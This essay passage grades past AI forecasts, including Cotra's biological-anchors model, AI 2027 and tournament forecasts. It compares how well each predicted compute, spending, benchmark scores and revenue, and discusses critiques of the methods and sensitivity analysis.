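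1.1 × 10²³ × 10^5.7 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extended trend is too high by a factor of about 110. Compute actually grew 4.4-fold a year between the two models. After one year, the projections from the two rates differ by a factor of only 2.3, so a grader who checked in 2020 might have blamed the gap on chance.

OpenAI's 2018 post described a trend, and readers who extended it for seven years were making their own forecast. Cotra cited the post in support of a $1 billion training run by 2025 but assumed much slower growth than it described. If compute use had kept growing at the 2018 rate and compute had become cheaper as fast as she expected, spending would have risen from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion by early 2023.

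Some tournament participants had also argued, correctly, that such growth could not continue. But they concluded that there would be almost no growth, and the actual rate settled between that and the earlier pace.

### Forecasts by forecaster and type

The table combines these results with the forecasts graded in earlier sections.

| Forecaster | Spending and compute | Test scores | Revenue and public attention |
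|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Too low, by 1.4 to 11 times | Too low | Not graded |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Between slightly high and seven times too low | Too low, but by less | Not graded |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Not asked | Close on most | Revenue half the actual figure, public concern too high |
| Readers who extended OpenAI's 2018 trend | About 110 times too high by 2025 | None | None |
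| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run close, algorithmic progress far too low | None | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Mostly met | GPQA nearly mastered, as he expected | Revenue of one company too high |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Mostly on schedule | SWE-bench late, time horizons on schedule or a third behind | Revenue on schedule or ahead, public attention too high |

The claim holds most clearly for *AI 2027*. It partly holds for Aschenbrenner, whose main capability forecast has not come due. The AGI forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel can't be graded yet either, because its median date is 2050.

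Cotra forecast raw compute well, but she underestimated algorithmic progress, so her forecast of effective compute was too low by a factor of 40 to 90 over five years. People who argue that scaling forecasters got the inputs right usually leave this out, even though the dates in her model depend on effective compute.

The AI Digest respondents and the 2018 trend are exceptions to this claim. The respondents were more accurate on test scores than on the one economic question, and the 2018 trend, an input forecast, did worse than any capability forecast in the table. The superforecasters did not do well on either kind of forecast.

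Forecasters' initial views of AI progress predict whether their forecasts were too high or too low better than the subject of the forecast does. People sceptical of fast progress underestimated almost everything to do with AI, while those who expected it were about right on hardware but overestimated how much the public would notice.

### Why inputs might be easier to predict

One explanation is that companies announce their spending years ahead. This fits Aschenbrenner's 2024 checkpoints, which largely described clusters that companies were already building. It does not fit Cotra's forecast, which she made five years ahead, before any company had announced such a run. Companies also keep some training runs secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2022, which weakens the explanation further.

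Company statements can also overestimate spending. Cottier and colleagues report that Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. Orion, the most expensive run known from that year, probably cost less than half that. Cottier and colleagues instead extended the 2.4-fold yearly growth from GPT-4, which gives a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, which suggests that their forecast is about on track.

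A second explanation is that compute has a clean unit, FLOP. Different estimates of a run's FLOP are usually within a factor of two or three of each other. Dollars are a much less clean unit, since estimates of the cost of GPT-4's final run are $40 million or $78 million depending on the method. The tournament's spending question was in dollars, which is one reason it is so hard to grade. A question about the FLOP of the largest run would have removed most of that uncertainty, though outsiders would still have had to estimate the FLOP.

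Companies may also act on the forecasts. A company that believes scaling will work can decide to buy more chips, but it can't make a model able to do a researcher's job just by deciding to. Companies do work towards benchmarks, though. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements and that some people's whole job is to raise scores on it, yet the score fell short of the forecast. It is hard to tell whether forecasts changed company budgets or whether forecasters and companies had both read the same scaling laws.

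Cotra's interim figures count against any simple version of this explanation. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, including runs that were never released. The most expensive run that Epoch AI lists up to the end of 2021 cost about $4 million. Even allowing for a secret run several times larger, and for her higher rental prices, companies were well behind her schedule. A grader who stopped in 2021 would have listed her spending forecast among the failures, but companies later caught up.

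### When the test is the problem

Flawed tests can also make a capability forecast look worse or better than it was. SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI thought that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, too few to explain the shortfall. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, so the median forecast was slightly above the combined result of all those models.

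The faulty test cases that OpenAI found in its 2026 audit could change that judgement. If the tests reject correct answers on more than 12% of the problems, a model that solves every problem properly scores below 88%. The forecasters may then have been right about coding ability and wrong about the test, but we couldn't tell from the score. The same problem applies to the 85% forecast in *AI 2027*.

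Other questions in the survey had smaller problems:

- Epoch AI first settled OSWorld at 66.3% and later changed the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.
- The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them.
- Some respondents expected low Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid publishing high ones, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose.
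- One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and the question could not be settled.

Bounded scores also make forecast errors look smaller. If a benchmark score is already at 72% and its practical ceiling is about 90%, a forecast between the two can miss by at most about 18 points. Revenue has no such ceiling, so a forecast of it can miss by any amount. This probably explains part of the difference between the good benchmark forecasts and the poor revenue forecast in the 2025 survey.

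A forecaster can name the edition of a test and also say beforehand what happens if the test is found to be faulty. The grader could void the question, rescore it on a corrected edition or refer it to a named panel. Each choice is defensible, but a grader who chooses after seeing the score can change the verdict.

### Different time spans and few independent cases

The forecasts also cover different lengths of time. The 2025 survey's forecasts covered one year, the tournament's spending question a little over two, and Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run five. Most forecasts of human-level AI cover longer periods than these, or their target dates have not arrived. Errors in growth rates have more time to compound in longer forecasts, so comparing a two-year forecast of chip purchases with a ten-year forecast of AGI gives little evidence of whether chips are easier to predict.

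A fair comparison uses forecasts that the same people made at the same time for about the same date, and only two cases qualify. *AI 2027* supports the claim, since compute is mostly on time while test scores are behind its forecast. The tournament's superforecasters were too low on both, so their forecasts don't support it.

The other rows add less evidence than they seem to, because they are not independent. Epoch AI found that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. The forecasters also overlap. Cotra, whose own forecast has a row in the table, came third among the survey's 421 respondents, and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, helped write the survey's analysis. Graders rely on Epoch AI for most of the compute and cost estimates, so an error in its figure for Grok 4 would change the verdicts on Cotra, Aschenbrenner and the 2018 trend.

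Most of the surprises since 2022 also come from two developments, the investment boom after ChatGPT and the arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster who missed the boom underestimated spending, chips and revenue together. So few separate events can't establish that inputs are generally easier to predict than capability, and the pattern might have been reversed in a different decade.

In the tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about quantities that change slowly and about unlikely events that did not happen. Trend-following would have done badly on the 2018 compute figures, so its success depends on how long the trend has lasted and how far someone extends it.

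The next matched test comes in 2030, when the tournament's second set of questions resolves. That set again covers the cost of the largest run, along with whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99/91).

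## Finding the assumption that failed

A forecast depends on several assumptions. When it fails, at least one of them was false, but the failure doesn't show which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Anyone attached to a theory can therefore keep it by blaming a different assumption.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and reject another assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, so he proposed another unseen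 planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

Cotra's date of about 2050 depends on how much compute transformative AI needs, how fast compute gets cheaper, how much companies spend and how quickly algorithms improve. It also assumes that researchers can build the system soon after they can afford the compute. The date is more than twenty years away, so it hasn't failed yet. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten counts it as a miss because most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but he is comparing one forecast with other forecasts. The inputs are easier to judge because there are five years of data on each.

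### Alexander's verdict and a reply to it

In February 2026 Alexander concluded that Cotra's framework had held up and that most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured gain was about 200%. He credited the framework with being right about several things he had doubted in 2020, including that AI would improve mainly because companies built enormous data centers and that researchers could express the value of new techniques as a multiple of compute. He found only two breaks in the trends, one in the growth of training runs around 2010, before Cotra wrote, and one in time horizons around 2024. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, which also relies on compute forecasts, so he has some stake in the framework.

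He is a little generous in thinking that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have made the forecast very close. In the simplified twelve-OOM calculation, that correction moves the date only to about 2036. Reaching the early 2030s also requires faster compute growth after 2025 than Cotra assumed.

Critics replied that the anchors were at fault. Averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, because some of the errors cancel. It can also help if a forecaster doesn't know which of several real possibilities is true. Critics argued that neither reason applies if nobody has a good reason to trust the method that produced the estimates. In their view, a forecaster who includes the nervous systems of ancient worms in an estimate has probably made other mistakes too, and the extreme anchors cancelling out is no evidence that the middle ones are right.

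This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it can't explain the late date. With the same anchors and weights but the measured growth rates, the model gives the early 2030s. If the critics are right, that date is a coincidence. Alexander admits that the anchors may have done well by luck and that it is still hard to tell.

The critics also argued that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because they gave developers large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander thinks the change was too small to matter over twelve OOMs. If test-time compute replaces two or three OOMs of training compute, it moves Cotra's date by two or three years at the measured growth rate, or by five to eight years at the slower rate in her model, which is still much less than her total error. The critics have a stronger case against forecasts that cover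 only a few OOMs, such as Aschenbrenner's.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole approach. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, and argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which forecasters can plot on a graph;
- how fast people learn to build AI, which is much harder to measure;
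- the compute needed at each level of knowledge, about which they know almost nothing.

Ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. He compared careful work on the first to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Anyone looking for the failed assumption faces the same temptation. Algorithmic progress is easy to blame because Epoch AI can measure it, but the assumed compute requirement might be just as wrong, and nobody can measure that yet.

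Yudkowsky also argued that a brain's computing speed is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than its power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation differently too.

One of his warnings has proved almost exactly right. He wrote that even a small change in methods would make Cotra's calculations obsolete if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Measured costs fell by two thirds every year. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parts for each input. He didn't expect it to go far, but it is one of the techniques that have made training cheaper.

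He was less successful in predicting what would follow. He expected developers to use compute in ways that a term for algorithmic progress could not capture, but forecasters have so far been able to describe the gains as a multiple of compute. He also suspected that scaling up the GPT design to the size Cotra calculated would fail because its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3. GPT-4 was a large improvement, and judging by the 2026 models, bigger pretraining runs still seem to help. Nobody has trained a network of the size he was discussing, so his exact claim is still open.

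Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a different argument. If deep learning wasn't going to produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to find something faster, so AGI should come sooner than Cotra's median either way. This argument is persuasive but doesn't imply a particular date. Yudkowsky rarely gave one, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Cotra's figure was 8%, so if AGI arrived by then, the result would favour his forecast by about 6 to 1, and if it didn't, the result would favour hers by less than 2 to 1.

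Karnofsky defended the report on narrower grounds in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method was still useful for setting bounds. An upper bound on the compute required is a weaker claim than a median date, and an early arrival can't refute it. Yudkowsky anticipates this defence in his essay and rejects it, arguing that nobody knows whether a network of the kind Cotra describes would reach human-level intelligence.

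### Moore's law and fixed inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model got its results mostly from assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. By nostalgebraist's account, the model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing never gets cheaper, 52% if its price falls by about three OOMs, and 78% if it falls as far as Cotra expected. The price matters over a century, but each OOM it falls adds only about six or seven percentage points, because Cotra spread her probabilities over about twenty OOMs of compute.

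So far the price of compute has fallen slightly faster than Cotra assumed. Whether that continues matters much more if AGI takes until 2060 than if it arrives in the early 2030s. So the objection was wrong about which assumption would fail first, but it could still prove right about the later dates.

A side remark in the same critique has held up better. nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and pointed out that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition. Alexander reached essentially the same conclusion with five more years of data.

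Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed Cotra's model and got earlier dates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he says that he collected his disagreements first and would have argued for later dates if they had led there. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though Alexander notes that he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values, not ranges, for the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms.

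The measured rate of algorithmic progress has since been far higher than Cotra's fixed value, consistent with Hobbhahn's objection. His further claim, that the 2020 report "puts too little weight on short timelines", can't be settled yet. By December 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier, so the next few years will test his forecast as well as Cotra's.

### What the arrival date could settle

Only the arrival of human-level AI can test the assumed compute requirement. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7x a year, each of Cotra's anchors corresponds to a date. The table starts from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020.

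| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Year developers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | late 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | late 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | early 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | mid-2034 |

Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to learn to use a given amount of compute, so AI could arrive that much later than each date without contradicting the anchor. The last row is also doubtful, because spending probably can't grow at the present rate beyond about 2032.

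An arrival between 2031 and 2036 would fit Cotra's median requirement, and the growth rates would then explain nearly all of the error in her late date. An arrival in 2028 would suggest that her requirement was also about three OOMs too high, but it could equally mean that someone had found a method her model didn't describe, as Yudkowsky expected. A grader couldn't tell which from the date alone and would have to look at how the developer built the system and how much compute it took.

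If developers pass 10³⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms and spend several years there without building transformative AI, they will have ruled out about 70% of the probability in Cotra's model. Either the requirement would be near or above the evolution anchor, or compute was never the main obstacle. Alexander's claim that the framework held would then look premature.

### Telling a repair from a rescue

Forecasters who have missed usually change an assumption and carry on. Le Verrier did this twice, and the change was a success for Uranus and a failure for Mercury. Three conditions help to distinguish a real repair from a change that merely rescues the forecast:

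- Someone measured the new value independently, without choosing it to produce the desired date.
- The new value also fits the data from before the miss.
- The corrected forecast makes a new prediction that could fail.

A change that meets all three can still be wrong. The conditions only show that the forecaster has taken a risk in making it.

**Replacing the growth rates.** Epoch AI's measurements don't depend on anyone's view of when AGI will arrive, but they only partly fit the earlier data. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2021, while the older study that Cotra relied on found only about 1.7x a year. The corrected model predicts human-level AI in the early 2030s, which could easily turn out to be wrong. Replacing the growth rates is still a real repair, but it has two other weaknesses.

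Algorithms and compute may not be separate inputs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from techniques that help more as training runs get larger. Techniques that help equally at every scale accounted for less than 10% of the total. If so, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Suppose spending stops growing and cheaper chips increase compute by only 1.3x a year. If algorithms still improve 3.0x a year, two more OOMs of effective compute take 3.4 years. If algorithmic gains also drop to 1.3x a year, those two OOMs take nearly nine years.

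The other weakness appears with older data. Yudkowsky calculated that, at Cotra's rate, methods from 2006 could match any result from 2021 if given about fifty times as much compute. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. At the measured rate of threefold a year, the multiple becomes 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. That sounds less absurd, but if the old methods stopped improving at some size, no amount of compute would have been enough. The repair therefore holds within the deep learning era but doesn't describe the change that began it, and another change of that kind would break the model again.

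**Cotra's 2022 revision.** Cotra's 2020 model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) as close to her own view at the time. She then moved her median from 2050 to 2040. The part of that shift that came from cheaper compute counts as a repair under the first condition, because it relied on chip specifications and the prices that large companies pay.

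The correction fits actual training runs less well. Her original price, improved at the rate she assumed, implies about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and the correction raises that to between 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and 5.6 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply about 10¹⁸. The true price was therefore lower than she first thought, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 6 to 14. In her model, a factor of 2.5 shifts the forecast by about one year.

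The remaining years of the revision are harder to check because they reflect a change in judgement about how much compute AI needs, which may be reasonable but can't be compared with a price list. The revision did include one near-term prediction, a lower chance of a $1 billion training run by 2025, and her earlier forecast turned out better.

**The AI Futures Project's changing dates.** AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that its authors' timelines had become longer during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The change meets all three conditions:

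- Part of the evidence came from outside, in METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.
- The group applied the result to the past, by lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping when *AI 2027* came out.
- It named the measures it would watch next, including studies of research speed-up, company revenue and time horizons, and repeated the scenario's figures for the end of 2026.

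The group then raised its estimate of the scenario's pace and moved its median dates earlier during 2026, and METR's study of Anthropic led it to move them earlier again in November. The November change meets the first condition because METR made the measurement. It doesn't yet meet the second, because in August the group's model had given a speed-up that large very little chance. Keeping only the model runs that agree with METR hides the model's error without explaining it. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could fail, but the group excludes deliberate slowdowns, so a grader would need to decide beforehand what counts as one.

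The group moved its dates in both directions within about a year, which suggests that it was following the evidence, though perhaps too closely. Critics could call this indecision, but Yudkowsky argues in his essay that someone who can predict the direction of their next change of mind should already have made it. Revisions that always went the same way would therefore suggest that the group was adjusting too little each time.

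### A sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster changes one input at a time across its plausible range and sees how far the answer moves. Cotra did one and gave readers a spreadsheet so that they could try their own values. In his 2022 post on the dispute, Alexander paraphrased the defence that the model "isn't very sensitive" to algorithmic progress, which was the input he later blamed.

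A simplified version of the model shows how this could happen. It again assumes a gap of twelve OOMs from 2020. Spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2.75 years, the middle of Cotra's range. Together they add 0.38 OOM a year, so the gap closes in about 2052. The table changes one input at a time but keeps spending growth fixed, because Cotra capped spending and faster growth would mostly reach the cap sooner.

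| Input | Range | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | halves every 2 to 4 years | 2049 to 2056 |
| Algorithms, range Cotra used | requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 2048 to 2054 |
| Algorithms, range in the studies she cited | requirement halves every 13 to 36 months | 2042 to 2052 |
| Compute requirement | short horizon to long horizon | 2042 to 2061 |

Varying algorithmic progress within Cotra's own range barely changes the forecast date, but varying it across the range in the studies she was reading moves the date by ten years, more than the price of compute does. Only the compute requirement has a larger effect, and she had spent most of her time on that. She would have seen from this analysis that algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least, was the next one to work on.

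It would not have given her the right value. At the measured 3.0x a year, the gap closes in about 2036, which is outside every range in the table. The 2020 studies covered easier or older problems, so someone would have had to measure progress on language models to find the true rate.

Treating the rate as uncertain would still have helped, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues. Cotra used single estimates for price, algorithms and spending, so the final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about them. The critic expected better estimates to make the dates later, mainly because the price of compute had recently been halving only every three to four years. It has since halved roughly every 1.5 to 2.3 years. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty should also increase the chance of AGI by 2030.

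A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Cotra's model gave about a 15% chance by 2036. Suppose she had given a 50% chance to her central rate of algorithmic progress, and 25% each to no progress and 3.0x a year.

1. With no progress, developers in 2036 have about 1.7 OOMs less effective compute than her model expected. Her model reaches that level in about 2031, when its probability is 10%.
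2. At 3.0x a year, they have about 5.9 OOMs more. Her model reaches that level in about 2051, when its probability is about 49%.
3. The weighted average is 0.25 × 10% + 0.5 × 15% + 0.25 × 49%, or about 22%.

The chance by 2036 rises by almost half, even though she would have thought faster and slower algorithmic progress equally likely. This is because her probability curve is steeper above 15% than below it, so faster progress adds more probability than slower progress removes. The calculation ignores her limit on total algorithmic gains, which would reduce the effect somewhat. She could have made this change in 2020 without new data.
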